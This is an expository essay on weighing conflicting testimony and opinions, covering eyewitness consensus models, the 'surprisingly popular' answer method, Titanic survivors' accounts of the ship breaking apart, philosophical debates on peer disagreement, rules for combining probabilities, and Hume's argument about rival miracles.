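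A later experiment directly tested whether differences between witnesses matter. In it, 121 people watched a simulated crime and answered 128 true-or-false questions. The researchers then formed some groups whose members were about equally competent and others whose members differed widely in competence. Both the majority and the consensus method were more accurate than individual witnesses, and larger groups increased this advantage. The consensus method produced the most accurate reconstructions when applied to the groups with unequal members. The method therefore helps investigators most when some witnesses had a much better chance to see the crime than others.

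The model's results can look more certain than they are. In the first experiment, the model gave its chosen answers an average probability of 96 per cent. At that rate, about four of the 110 answers would have been wrong, but 18 were. Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues treat the high probabilities as an advantage over the majority rule, whose certainty they measured by the share of witnesses who agreed with the majority. That share averaged 81 per cent, almost exactly how often the majority was right.

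### When most witnesses share an error

The students were probably too certain because some of their mistakes were not guesses. On the hardest question, only two of the 30 students (7 per cent) were right. If all 30 had been guessing with even chances, the probability of so few being right would have been less than one in a million. Something in the films or in the students' expectations must have led nearly all of them to the same wrong answer.

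Cultural consensus theory cannot detect a mistake that most witnesses share, because it treats agreement beyond chance as a sign of knowledge. As a group, 41 Californian students got only one question wrong. Most of them said that an actor named Burton had played the title role in the film *Spartacus*, but it was Kirk Douglas. The probabilities for the group's answers were all so close to 0 or 1 that they did not show this answer to be doubtful.

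Shared errors can also distort the estimates of who is competent. Suppose that three independent witnesses are each right 80 per cent of the time, and that four others have talked and all repeat the answers of one person who is right only 60 per cent of the time. Because these four always agree, the best fit to the equations gives each of them a competence close to 1 instead of the true 0.2. It gives the three good witnesses about 0.14 instead of the true 0.6. The weighted answers would then be the same as those of the four who had talked.

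A careful investigator could detect the problem in this case, because the three good witnesses agree with one another on 68 per cent of the questions, while competences of 0.14 imply agreement on only 51 per cent. This evidence exists only because some witnesses stayed out of the conversation. If all seven had repeated the same story, their answers would have fitted the theory perfectly.

Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues acknowledge these dangers and also warn about leading questions and stereotypes. A witness who remembers little but describes what people usually expect in a quarrel may agree with many others and so receive too much weight. The researchers recommend questioning witnesses early and separately, and avoiding questions to which a stereotype suggests an answer.

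### Answers that are more popular than people expect

When most people are wrong, it can help to ask them what they think others will say. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method based on this idea in 2017. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. The two sides were about equally confident, so giving more weight to confident people did not correct the mistake.

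The researchers also asked each person to predict how many others would say yes. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who said no also tended to expect a majority for yes, presumably because they could see why someone would choose Philadelphia. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted on average, and the method chooses this "surprisingly popular" answer.

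The method can also favour the majority's answer. Most people correctly said that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and the method selected that answer because more people said yes than predicted.

McCoy uses a simple model of the two questions to show why predictions contain information that votes and confidence do not. In the model of the Philadelphia question, everyone starts with a probability of 7/12 that Philadelphia is the capital. If it were, 20 people in 21 would vote yes, but it isn't, so only two in three do. Everyone knows these figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, and each person treats their own inclination to say yes or no as evidence.

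By Bayes' rule, a person who votes yes should be 67 per cent sure they are right, and a person who votes no should be 83 per cent sure. To predict the vote, each person averages the two possible results, 95 per cent yes and 67 per cent yes, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Yes voters predict that 86 per cent will vote yes, and no voters predict 71 per cent. The average of all the predictions is 81 per cent, well above the actual 67 per cent.

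People who start with a different probability can produce the same votes and the same confidence when the right answer is yes. For Columbia, this happens if everyone starts out thinking there is a one-third chance that it is the capital, and if two thirds of people would vote yes if it were the capital and one sixth would if it were not.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
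| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish these two questions, so no method that combines just the votes and the confidence could get both right.

The general proof for yes-or-no questions works in the same way. Under the model's assumptions, an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. People who are not completely certain predict a vote share between those two results, so as long as some people are uncertain, the average prediction for the true answer is too low. The proof assumes a very large group of people who reason perfectly, begin with the same probabilities and know how the vote would split in each case.

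Few people meet these conditions, but the method still worked fairly well when the researchers tested it on 490 yes-or-no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21 per cent fewer mistakes than a simple majority vote. On the 210 questions for which they had also asked about confidence, it made 21 per cent fewer mistakes than votes weighted by confidence.

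On questions about state capitals, the method made 48 per cent fewer mistakes than the majority, but on general knowledge questions it made only 14 per cent fewer. For 81 per cent of the general knowledge questions, the average prediction was within ten points of an even split. If everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's answer.

The artwork experiment shows how a group of experts can do worse than its individual members. The researchers asked 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30 per cent chance of answering yes, but a majority answered yes only about 10 per cent of the time. Each of them knew that expensive works are rare and so leaned towards a low price. Counting their votes in effect counted this shared knowledge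 20 times. The professionals expected few votes for a high price, so the surprisingly popular method could accept a high price when only about a quarter of them voted for it.

McCoy later extended the approach to questions without a fixed list of answers, using ten problems from a cognitive reflection test, in which a wrong answer often comes to mind first. People gave their own answers and predicted the most common answers of others. On all ten problems, weighting people by how surprisingly common their answers were gave more support to the correct answer than weighting them by confidence.

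Inaccurate predictions can make the method fail. If the few who know the truth assume that everyone else knows it too, they will predict too many votes for the correct answer, and it may no longer look surprisingly popular. Anyone who wants a particular answer to win can also predict few votes for it. McCoy discusses another objection, about a secret sect whose members believe, based on false information that others lack, that the world will end tomorrow. Nobody outside the sect expects anyone to believe this, so even a handful of votes could make it surprisingly popular.

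The sect is a serious problem for applying the method to witnesses, because someone who secretly received a false account of a crime would look just like someone who had seen what others missed. The tests also concerned facts and expert judgements, not memories of an event. A witness with an unusually good view might know that others would give a different answer, but many witnesses have little idea what others could see. An answer that is surprisingly popular among witnesses is therefore a reason to investigate how the minority came to believe it.

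### Did the Titanic break in two?

When the Titanic sank in April 1912, many survivors watched from lifeboats but disagreed about whether the ship had broken apart. Encyclopedia Titanica's *The Titanic Break Up* cites researcher Bill Wormstedt's count of the survivors who testified about this at the official inquiries. Thirteen said the ship broke apart and four said it sank in one piece, but the inquiries did not believe the thirteen.

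The four included two of the ship's officers. In an exchange quoted in Encyclopedia Titanica's *The Facts*, an American senator asked the second officer, Charles Lightoller, whether the ship had broken in two, and Lightoller replied that it was "absolutely intact". The third officer, Herbert Pitman, also said that it had not broken. Those who told the American inquiry that they saw it break included the seamen Frank Osman, George Moore, Edward Buley and Frank Evans, and a steward, George Crowe.

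Two passengers, Colonel Archibald Gracie and Lawrence Beesley, soon published books that supported the officers. According to Encyclopedia Titanica, the public accepted this version for decades, and many people came to believe that very few survivors had reported a break.

It can be reasonable to prefer four witnesses to thirteen. If all the witnesses were independent and each of the thirteen were right 60 per cent of the time, the four could outweigh them by each being right at least 79 per cent of the time. An officer might well be that much better than a steward at judging the ship's speed or explaining how its watertight doors worked. But to notice whether a dark hull has broken, a witness needs a clear view at the right moment, and an officer's rank can't make up for not having one.

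The witnesses' positions would have been a more relevant check, though not decisive. Buley and Evans were in a lifeboat about 200 yards away, and Buley told the senators that "we could see the afterpart afloat, and there was no forepart to it". Three other seamen, who estimated they were about a quarter of a mile away, could not say whether the ship had broken. But Lightoller, who survived on an overturned boat, may have been closer than any of them. The wireless operator Harold Bride, who reached the same boat, estimated that he was only 150 feet from the ship when it sank.

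Missing a break in the dark is also easier than imagining one. The ship's lights had gone out before it sank, and one witness described it as a black mass. Suppose that a witness would report a break half the time if one happened and 10 per cent of the time if none did, and would otherwise say that the ship was intact. A report of a break then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of one, while a report that the ship was intact has a ratio of only 1.8 against it, so one witness who reported a break would outweigh two who said the ship was intact.

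Osman, Buley, Crowe and Evans also agreed on an unexpected detail. They all said that after the front part had gone, the stern settled back in the water before it sank. Nothing would have made a ship sinking in one piece do this, and people who had only imagined a break would have been unlikely to add the same movement. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent reports, because Buley and Evans shared a lifeboat and the survivors had days to talk before they testified, but Osman and Crowe watched from two other boats.

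The American inquiry could have collected more evidence on whether the ship broke. The steward John Hardy said he had a full view of the sinking, and the fifth officer, Harold Lowe, described the ship's angle in its final plunge, but neither said whether it had broken. Another twelve witnesses said nothing about the sinking. An obvious comparison is between Pitman and Alfred Olliver, a quartermaster in the same lifeboat, who thought the ship had broken but admitted he had not seen it plainly.

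Robert Ballard found the wreck in pieces in 1985, which showed that the seamen and the steward had been right that the ship had broken apart. Early analyses of the wreck then suggested that the hull began to tear at the top. No survivor had reported seeing the ship split from the top down, so people doubted the witnesses again. But a witness several hundred feet away at night could easily have missed where the tear began and still have seen the stern floating on its own.

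## What to believe when equally able people disagree

The wreck settled whether the Titanic had broken apart, but many disagreements are never resolved by such evidence. Two doctors who have examined the same patient may reach opposite conclusions, and each must then decide how far to trust their own. Unlike an inquiry weighing the reports of witnesses, each doctor has to assess their own judgement as well as someone else's.

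Philosophers hold roughly two kinds of view about disagreement between epistemic peers. Conciliationists think each peer must move their confidence towards the other's, while defenders of steadfast views think a peer may sometimes keep their confidence unchanged.

### The horse race and the restaurant bill

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) imagines two friends who watch a horse race and consider themselves equally good at judging such races. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other becomes equally confident that Horse B did. Elga thinks that once they learn that they disagree, each should consider the other just as likely to be right as themselves.

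Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes five friends who agree to add a 20 per cent tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. One works out in their head that each share is $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times. They usually agree, and when they disagree, each is right equally often. Neither is unusually tired, drunk or unsure this evening. Christensen thinks both should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

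Suppose that each of them gets such sums right 95 per cent of the time. Before they compare answers, each can be 95 per cent confident in their own. If the answers differ, each has about a 49 per cent chance of being right, and the chance that both are wrong is nearly 3 per cent.

Christensen thinks equally able people who disagree should also move towards each other's views when the evidence doesn't settle the answer. Two weather forecasters with equally good records study the same data, and one puts the probability of rain at 55 per cent while the other puts it at 45. Unless one of them has a special advantage, each should move towards the other's estimate.

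### The argument for equal weight

Elga calls this conclusion the equal weight view. We can set out the argument for it in four steps:

1. Before considering the question, each person thinks that if they disagree, the other is equally likely to be right.
2. They do disagree, and nothing about the circumstances suggests that either has done worse than usual.
3. In judging who is more likely to have made a mistake, neither may rely on their own reasoning about the disputed question.
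4. Each should therefore still think that the other is equally likely to be right.

Richard Feldman, whom Kelly quotes, similarly concludes that if one peer simply believes a claim and the other disbelieves it, without degrees of confidence, both should suspend judgement.

The first step is Elga's definition of a peer, and the second depends on the facts of the case. Most of the controversy is about the third step, the independence principle. Christensen defends it by considering a forecaster who argues, "The data indicate 55 per cent, my colleague said 45, so my colleague made the mistake." The forecaster is assuming the point in dispute. The forecaster also knew in advance that in any disagreement each of them would find their own reasoning convincing, so finding it convincing now is no evidence of being the one who is right.

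Elga also argues from repeated disagreements. Suppose it is reasonable to be 70 per cent confident that you are right whenever you and your friend disagree about who won a race. After 100 disagreements, without ever learning who won, you could be more than 99.99 per cent certain that you had been right more often than your friend. You would have concluded that you were the better judge merely by comparing answers, and your friend could do the same. Elga considers this absurd even if you are the better judge.

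Under the principle, people can still use other information. If you know that your friend reasons poorly in hot weather, and you expected beforehand to be right in 80 per cent of your hot-weather disagreements, you should be 80 per cent confident that you are right when one occurs. In general, Elga says, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given it before thinking the question through, taking into account what you have since learned about the circumstances. If you formed your opinion years before meeting your friend, you estimate that probability by setting aside your reasoning about the question.

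### When a peer's answer is absurd

Now suppose the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Hardly anyone thinks the two answers deserve equal weight, though the friend's record is as good as ever. This seems to count against the equal weight view.

Christensen replies that the person who got $43 has also used common sense to check that a share does not exceed the total. Such checks are much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not made one. The person therefore has a reason to think the friend made the mistake that does not depend on the disputed sum. Elga replies that you would have expected beforehand to be right in any disagreement where your friend's answer struck you as insane. If your friend found your answer equally insane, and each of you had been right about equally often in past disputes of this kind, the two answers would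 again deserve equal weight.

Kelly offers a simpler explanation, that the total on the bill rules out $450 whoever says it. The example therefore does not refute the equal weight view, but its defenders need a longer argument to reach the obvious answer.

Another of Christensen's examples shows that being very confident is not enough to justify dismissing a peer. A friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and the ticket's number is the sum of three six-digit numbers printed on it. You add them and find that the ticket has lost, as you expected. Your friend adds them and finds that it has won. Suppose that each of you adds correctly 99 times in 100 and that a mistake is equally likely to produce any of a million totals. Either the ticket won and you made a mistake, or it lost and your friend made a mistake that happened to produce the winning number. These are about equally likely,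 because the ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning and a mistake has the same chance of producing the winning number. The ticket now has about a 50 per cent chance of having won, although you were rightly 99.9999 per cent confident that it had lost.

### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly thinks the equal weight view overlooks the evidence that the two people started with. Suppose this evidence makes a hypothesis 20 per cent probable. One person judges the evidence correctly and is 20 per cent confident, while the other misjudges it and is 80 per cent confident. If they split the difference, both end up at 50 per cent, and they would have done so whatever the evidence supported. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who judged correctly should move as far as the person who did not.

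The result is even stranger when both people are wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a confidence of 30 per cent, but one person is 70 per cent confident and the other 90. They average their confidence levels to 80. On the equal weight view, 80 per cent is now the reasonable level of confidence, though neither person had a good reason to go above 30.

A defender of splitting the difference could say that it is necessary for a reasonable belief but does not guarantee one. Kelly objects that in the first example, both people would then be 50 per cent confident on the same total evidence, yet only one of them would be reasonable.

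In *Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, Ferrari and Pedersen describe Han van Wietmarschen's distinction between what a person's evidence supports and whether their belief is well grounded in that evidence. On his account, if a mathematician finds a valid proof and every colleague rejects it, the proof still supports the theorem, but the mathematician can no longer justifiably rely on it, because the disagreement undermines their claim to have recognised that support.

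Under Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged the original evidence. In the first example, both people should end up between 20 and 50 per cent, which is a smaller change for the one who judged correctly. How much smaller depends on the case, and Kelly denies that there is a general rule. Two people in the middle of a disagreement therefore can't use the view to work out which of them should move less.

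### Standing firm for the right reasons

In an earlier paper, Kelly defended a bolder position, now called the right-reasons view. It holds that the person who judged the evidence correctly may stand firm, while the other should change their mind. As Croce summarises the argument in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, the two peers' opposing opinions cancel out, so what they should believe depends only on the original evidence.

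Kelly later rejected this view because of a thought experiment in which a mathematician finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and rightly becomes almost certain of the result. A respected colleague studies the proof and declares it unsound. A second, a third and a fourth independently reach the same verdict, and eventually the whole profession agrees with them. It would be unreasonable for the mathematician to remain almost certain. But if the first colleague's verdict had deserved no weight, the mathematician would have been as confident as before when the second colleague disagreed, and could have ignored that verdict too, and so on. Even the first verdict must therefore carry some weight.

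Kelly also gives two reasons why opposing opinions do not cancel out. The better one is that nobody can be certain of having judged the evidence correctly, and a peer's disagreement makes it more likely that one has made a mistake. Kelly compares this to learning that one is drunk. A drunk person's reasoning may be flawless on a particular occasion, but they should still trust it less. The other reason is that adding two opposing opinions increases the share of the total evidence that favours neither side, which supposedly pushes both people towards agnosticism. This is unconvincing, because opposing reports of equal weight leave the odds unchanged, however large a share of the evidence they make up.

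### What happens as the number of peers grows

Each new peer's opinion adds higher-order evidence, while the original evidence stays the same. Kelly concludes that with enough independent peers, their opinions matter far more than the original evidence. If an unlimited number of peers were evenly divided, they should all suspend judgement, even if the original evidence favoured one side. If a large number had separately committed the same fallacy, it would usually be reasonable for them to believe the conclusion once they learned that they all agreed. For large groups of independent peers, the total evidence view and the equal weight view therefore have almost the same implications.

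Elga also accepts that if you have 99 peers, your own careful thought should count for only a hundredth of the total, though this can seem wrong. If all 99 got the same answer to a sum and you got another, you should become extremely confident that they were right. Elga treats this as an instance of Condorcet's theorem.

The theorem requires opinions to be independent, but philosophers' opinions often are not. Kelly cites G. A. Cohen's observation about the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Nearly all the philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford accepted that the distinction was important, while most of those who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could not believe this was an accident. Someone trying to decide the question should therefore count many of these opinions as repetitions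 of what a few teachers thought. The more opinions are repeated in this way, the more the original arguments matter compared with the number of people on each side.

### Lackey's middle position

Jennifer Lackey thinks the right response depends on how well justified a person's confidence was at the start. On this justificationist view, people whose confidence was not strongly justified should revise it substantially. Someone whose confidence was strongly justified may stand firm if they also have information that their own mind and senses are working well but lack similar information about the other person, an advantage called a "symmetry-breaker".

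Ferrari and Pedersen illustrate this with Jen and Joe, who share a flat with Sarah. Joe looks across the dinner table and remarks on how much Sarah is enjoying her pasta. Jen sees nobody there. They normally regard each other as equally good observers, but Jen knows that she herself is sober, has good eyesight and has never hallucinated, and she doesn't know this about Joe. Lackey thinks Jen may keep believing that Sarah is not there.

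According to Croce, Lackey's view rejects the independence principle, because it lets Jen's strong justification count against Joe. But the principle can also favour Jen. Suppose someone with Jen's information about herself would be wrong about whether a person is at the table once in 10,000 times, and a flatmate she knows less about would be wrong or joking once in 100. If exactly one of them is right, it is Jen about 99 per cent of the time. The principle allows this calculation because it doesn't use Jen's belief about whether Sarah is at the table.

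The lottery example also suggests that the symmetry-breaker matters more than the strength of the original justification. You had an excellent reason to think the ticket had lost, but no reason to think you were better at adding than your friend. If Joe could likewise show that he was sober and had good eyesight, Jen would lose her symmetry-breaker, and under Lackey's view she could no longer keep her belief unchanged. The justificationist view and a careful version of the equal weight view therefore agree in many ordinary cases.

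### Trusting oneself

Some philosophers think that both sides of a disagreement may stand firm. Croce describes one argument for this view, from self-trust. Nobody can form a belief without trusting their own faculties, so it is reasonable to give one's own judgement a special role. Elga's argument about the 100 races is most effective against this position, as Kelly agrees. If everyone may give their own opinion extra weight, the worse judge may also conclude from a long series of disagreements that they are the better one.

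Another argument, which Croce attributes to Peter van Inwagen, is that peers never share quite all their evidence. A philosopher may have an insight that is impossible to put into words, and it may be good evidence for that philosopher. But the opponent may well have an equally private insight on the other side. Unless the philosopher has reason to think that only one of them has such an insight, the disagreement is as balanced as before.

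A further argument is that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one opinion. Kelly imagines two reasonable people, one 70 per cent confident in a hypothesis and the other slightly less. Each has always known that the other's level of confidence would be reasonable too, so it is hard to see why meeting someone who holds it should change their own. Kelly says that to avoid this argument, a defender of equal weight has to accept the uniqueness thesis, that any body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence rational.

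Christensen replies with a case in which more is at stake. Two doctors examine the same patient, and only two theories could explain the symptoms. One doctor is 65 per cent confident in the first theory because it is simpler, and the other is 65 per cent confident in the second because it fits the data better. The first theory calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment. It would be strange for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's opinion just as well. Kelly's example is persuasive because the two people hardly disagree. When the difference would change what they should do, it is much harder to call both opinions equally good and then act on one's own opinion.

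### When peers disagree about disagreement

Conciliationism seems to undermine itself. As Weatherson points out, the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers reject it, so its supporters seem bound to lose confidence in it.

In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that this refutes the view that one should give ground on every question. Elga instead recommends giving ground on many subjects but not on disagreement itself. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen admitted to being less confident in conciliationism than if all the excellent philosophers in the field endorsed it, but probably more confident than conciliationism allows.

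The objection shows that nobody can consistently follow an unrestricted rule of conciliation when able people reject that rule. But it gives the two friends in the restaurant no reason to prefer their own sums.

### Averaging opinions and combining evidence

Averaging is an obvious way to give two opinions equal weight, but not the only one. Croce gives the example of a couple who disagree about last year's holiday. One is 80 per cent confident that they went to Italy and the other is 40 per cent confident, so if they split the difference, both end up at 60 per cent. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) pointed out that supporters of the equal weight view had not stated a precise rule for changing one's confidence.

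Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose multiplying instead. If two people give a claim probabilities p and q, both should adopt this one:

new probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This is the multiplication rule for witnesses in another form. Suppose that both people began at 50 per cent and then received independent evidence. If one is now 80 per cent confident, their evidence must have had a likelihood ratio of 4. If the other is 40 per cent confident, their evidence had a ratio of 2/3, which counts slightly against the claim. Multiplying the two ratios gives 8/3, which corresponds to a probability of about 73 per cent.

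| The two opinions | Average | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% and 40% | 60% | 73% |
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 97% and 96% | 96.5% | 99.9% |

When two people are equally confident of opposite answers, as in the horse race, both methods give 50 per cent. The methods differ most when people agree. The last row comes from an example by Christensen that Easwaran and colleagues quote. A doctor is 97 per cent confident in the dose of a drug and asks a colleague, who works it out separately and is 96 per cent confident in the same dose. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though the colleague has just confirmed the answer. Easwaran and colleagues call it "synergy" when the combined opinion lies outside the range of the original ones.

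The result of averaging can also depend on the order in which people meet, which is another defect. Suppose someone who is 30 per cent confident meets one peer at 50 per cent and another at 80. Averaging with each in turn gives 60 per cent if the person meets the less confident peer first and 52.5 per cent in the other order. Averaging all three at once gives 53.3 per cent. Multiplication gives 63 per cent in all three cases.

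Both methods treat the two people equally, since swapping their opinions would not change the result. Someone can therefore accept the equal weight view but reject averaging.

Multiplication can count shared information more than once. Easwaran and colleagues describe friends planning a day at the beach in Southern California, where they all know it is sunny 80 per cent of the time. If two of them say that there is an 80 per cent chance of sun, neither has learned anything about that particular day, so the answer should stay at 80 per cent, but the simple formula gives 94. Counting only how far each opinion departs from the shared starting point avoids this error. If the two had looked at different forecasts and each become 90 per cent confident, this method would give a combined probability of 95 per cent, compared with 99 under the simple formula.

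*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes how multiplying two people's probabilities works particularly well for opinions about objective chances, where it in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Suppose two people know nothing about a bent coin at first, and then one sees it land heads in three of four tosses while the other sees heads in six of eight different tosses. If they multiply the probabilities they give to each possible bias, they reach the opinion of someone who saw nine heads in twelve tosses.

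### How peers differ from witnesses

Two witnesses to a robbery have made separate observations, so each gains new evidence about it when they compare notes. The same is true of the friends at the horse race. Each learns how the finish looked to the other, and the two observations balance. Kelly points out that the total evidence view therefore also requires them to suspend judgement. The race is a good example of when to split the difference, but it does not support the equal weight view over Kelly's.

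Jurors, by contrast, share their evidence, so a juror learns little about the crime from another's opinion beyond what it suggests about how to read the testimony. In an earlier paper, Kelly went further and argued that someone who already has all of a peer's evidence would count it twice by treating the peer's opinion as more evidence. Kelly later accepted that the opinion usually matters, because it is evidence about whether one has judged the shared evidence correctly. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion in online debates, still presents the earlier argument as part of Kelly's position.

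The difference becomes important when many people agree. Suppose that the evidence presented at a trial points to the truth 80 per cent of the time, and that each juror independently reads it correctly 90 per cent of the time. A juror is then right 74 per cent of the time, either by reading good evidence correctly or by misreading misleading evidence. The table compares such jurors with witnesses who are also right 74 per cent of the time but who each made their own observation. It shows the probability that each group is right if all its members agree, starting from even odds.

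| People who agree | Witnesses | Jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 89% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% |

Two or three jurors are enough to establish what the evidence supports, and more jurors add almost nothing. If the evidence is misleading, it will mislead nearly all of them. A new piece of evidence would be worth much more than another opinion about the existing evidence.

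Easwaran and colleagues make a similar calculation for Christensen's forecasters. Suppose both know that the data, properly understood, make the probability of rain either 60 or 40 per cent. A forecaster who is 75 per cent sure that it is 60 will be 55 per cent confident of rain. If a colleague independently reaches the same opinion, both can be 90 per cent sure that they have read the data correctly, which raises their confidence in rain to 58 per cent. Their confidence can never exceed 60 per cent, however many forecasters agree. If ten forecasters, each 55 per cent confident, multiplied their opinions about rain directly, they would wrongly arrive at 88 per cent.

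Agreement can sometimes be just as informative when people share the same evidence. Friends splitting a restaurant bill all see the same figures, but those figures determine the answer, so only their arithmetic can go wrong. If they make mistakes independently of each other, their answers count as much as those of independent witnesses.

It can also be hard to tell whether two people have the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of two experts who judge the sex of the same chick by eye. One is 70 per cent confident that it is male and the other is 90 per cent confident, but neither can say what they are responding to. They may have noticed different features, in which case they are more like witnesses who saw different things than jurors who heard the same testimony.

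### Whether being right is enough

Frank Osman was right when he told the American inquiry that the Titanic had broken apart, but the senators still needed a reason to trust him. Philosophers disagree partly about whether people who are right also need a reason to trust their own opinions.

According to the right-reasons view, someone who judged the evidence correctly need not change their mind because a peer disagrees. The trouble with this advice is that everyone in a disagreement thinks they judged correctly. If two peers are each 90 per cent confident and try to follow it, both will stand firm. Over many such disagreements, they will remain 90 per cent confident but be right, on average, at most half the time.

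Kelly replies that a difference can matter even when people find it hard to see. In one of Kelly's examples, you meet someone at a seminar who strikes you as sensible, and you come to regard them as a peer. In later weeks you often disagree, and their arguments and replies to objections seem weak to you. By the end of the term you no longer consider them a peer. Kelly thinks this can be reasonable if their arguments really were weak, but not if you were too dogmatic to see their merits, even though the two situations might feel the same to you. Elga's argument seems to rule out any such change of mind, which Kelly considers too strict.

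In the seminar, unlike in the 100 races, people hear each other's reasons. Comparing verdicts alone cannot show who is the better judge. But someone who contradicts themselves, misquotes a text or ignores an objection gives evidence beyond the disagreement itself, and a third person could often check it. The independence principle rules out judging someone less reliable merely because their conclusions seem wrong, but it need not rule out using this further evidence.

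Being right affects which conclusion the evidence supports, and a historian looking back may fairly say that the lone mathematician had the better case. But someone who has to decide before anyone can check needs some reason to think they are the one who is right.

### Opponents who are not peers

The equal weight view seems to require suspending judgement on almost every controversial question, since intelligent and well-informed people disagree about them. Elga thinks it doesn't, because political and moral opponents rarely count each other as peers.

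Elga gives the example of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have already discussed related questions, such as whether human beings have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of them. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to be wrong about it too. Beth may be just as clever, honest and well informed as Ann, but Ann does not think Beth is equally likely to be right on this question. A multiplication problem is different, because people can judge a friend's arithmetic without first agreeing on the answer.

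One could object that Ann is not entitled to assume she is right about the related questions, since Beth disputes those too. If Ann treated them all as one large question, she could no longer count Beth's other answers as evidence against Beth's judgement. Elga replies that setting so much aside would leave Ann with no definite opinion of Beth's moral judgement. She might still respect Beth's mathematics or taste in films, but they may also disagree about how far such abilities predict good moral reasoning, which is itself a moral question. The equal weight view then does not settle how Ann should respond to the disagreement.

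This protects Ann from having to suspend judgement, but it does not show that her confidence is justified. Beth can reason in exactly the same way about Ann, and at least one of them is wrong. If people need a positive reason to trust their own judgement over an opponent's, neither has one that is independent of the dispute. If it is enough to have no reason to regard the opponent as a peer, both may remain as confident as they were. Christensen (2011) argues in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* that the independence principle does not have the consequences some critics fear. Christensen adds that many less conciliatory views face some of the same difficulties, as do accounts of how to respond to any evidence that one's own thinking has gone wrong.

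Elga's argument applies most clearly when people disagree about nearly everything relevant. If Ann and Beth agreed on most political questions but not on abortion and a few related matters, Ann might well regard Beth as a peer, or almost one, and would have to give her opinion a good deal of weight. Disagreement should therefore trouble Ann most when it comes from people who usually agree with her. Elga thinks everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind rather than listen only to allies. He also thinks the equal weight view still requires much more deference than most people show.

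## Religious and moral disagreement

Christians and Muslims agree that God created the world but disagree about whether Jesus was divine. Theravada Buddhists generally do not believe in a creator. If believers are like witnesses, the Christian and the Muslim may resemble two people who saw the same robber but remember different coats, or two people who accuse different men, at least one of them wrongly. Which comparison fits depends on which claim we treat as central.

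### Hume's rival witnesses

David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* that anyone who testifies to one religion's miracles is in effect testifying against the miracles of all the others. Each religion offers its miracle stories as evidence that it is true, but religions contradict each other, so at most one can be. Hume compares this to a trial in which two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others say he was about 600 miles away at the time. He says a judge would suppose that the second pair discredits the first.

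The pairs cancel out if all four witnesses are equally reliable. But suppose each accuser is right 95 per cent of the time and each alibi witness 60 per cent. The accusations then have a combined likelihood ratio of 361 and the alibis 2.25, so together the reports favour guilt by about 160 to 1. Hume therefore also needs to show that no religion has much better witnesses than the rest. His other comparison suits this purpose better. If historians on Caesar's and Pompey's sides had each claimed victory in the same battle, nobody could now tell who had won.

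Miracles also differ from alibis because they happen at different times and places. The emperor Vespasian could have cured a blind man in Alexandria, as Tacitus reports, and a Catholic saint could have cured another centuries later. Several philosophers, including A. E. Taylor, have made this reply to *Of Miracles*. *Hume, Contrary Miracles, and Religion as We Find It*, a qualified defence of Hume, answers that a miracle separated from its religion in this way can no longer show that the religion is true. It concedes that the argument fails where religions accept one another's gods, since a miracle by a priest of Athena would make stories about Apollo more believable.

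Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, considers it technically incorrect to say that rival miracle stories must disconfirm each other, but thinks that the incompatibility of most religions still undermines the support their miracles give them. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose religions A and B each have a 10 per cent chance of being true, and there is an 80 per cent chance that neither is. Followers of a true religion report a miracle 90 per cent of the time. In one version, we know that followers of a false religion do so 50 per cent of the time. In the other, we know only that this rate is either 10 or 90 per cent, with equal probability.

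| Reports so far | A is true | A or B is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| A's followers report a miracle | 17% | 26% |
| B's followers report one too, false-report rate known | 16% | 31% |
| B's followers report one too, false-report rate unknown | 11% | 22% |

If we know how often people report miracles falsely, the rival report hardly weakens the case for religion A, and it supports the claim that one of the two religions is true. If we don't know, the rival report is evidence that people readily report miracles whether or not they happen, which removes most of the first report's support for religion A.

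Hume's case is therefore strongest as an argument about false alarms. He says that people enjoy wonders, like passing them on, and will even lie for a holy cause. In Millican's corrected version of Hume's rule about testimony, a report can raise the probability of an improbable event above one half only if a false report of that event would be even less probable. A newspaper's report of a winning lottery number can easily meet this condition, because misprints are spread over thousands of other numbers. False miracle stories are spread less evenly, because people especially like to tell stories about healings and returns from the dead.

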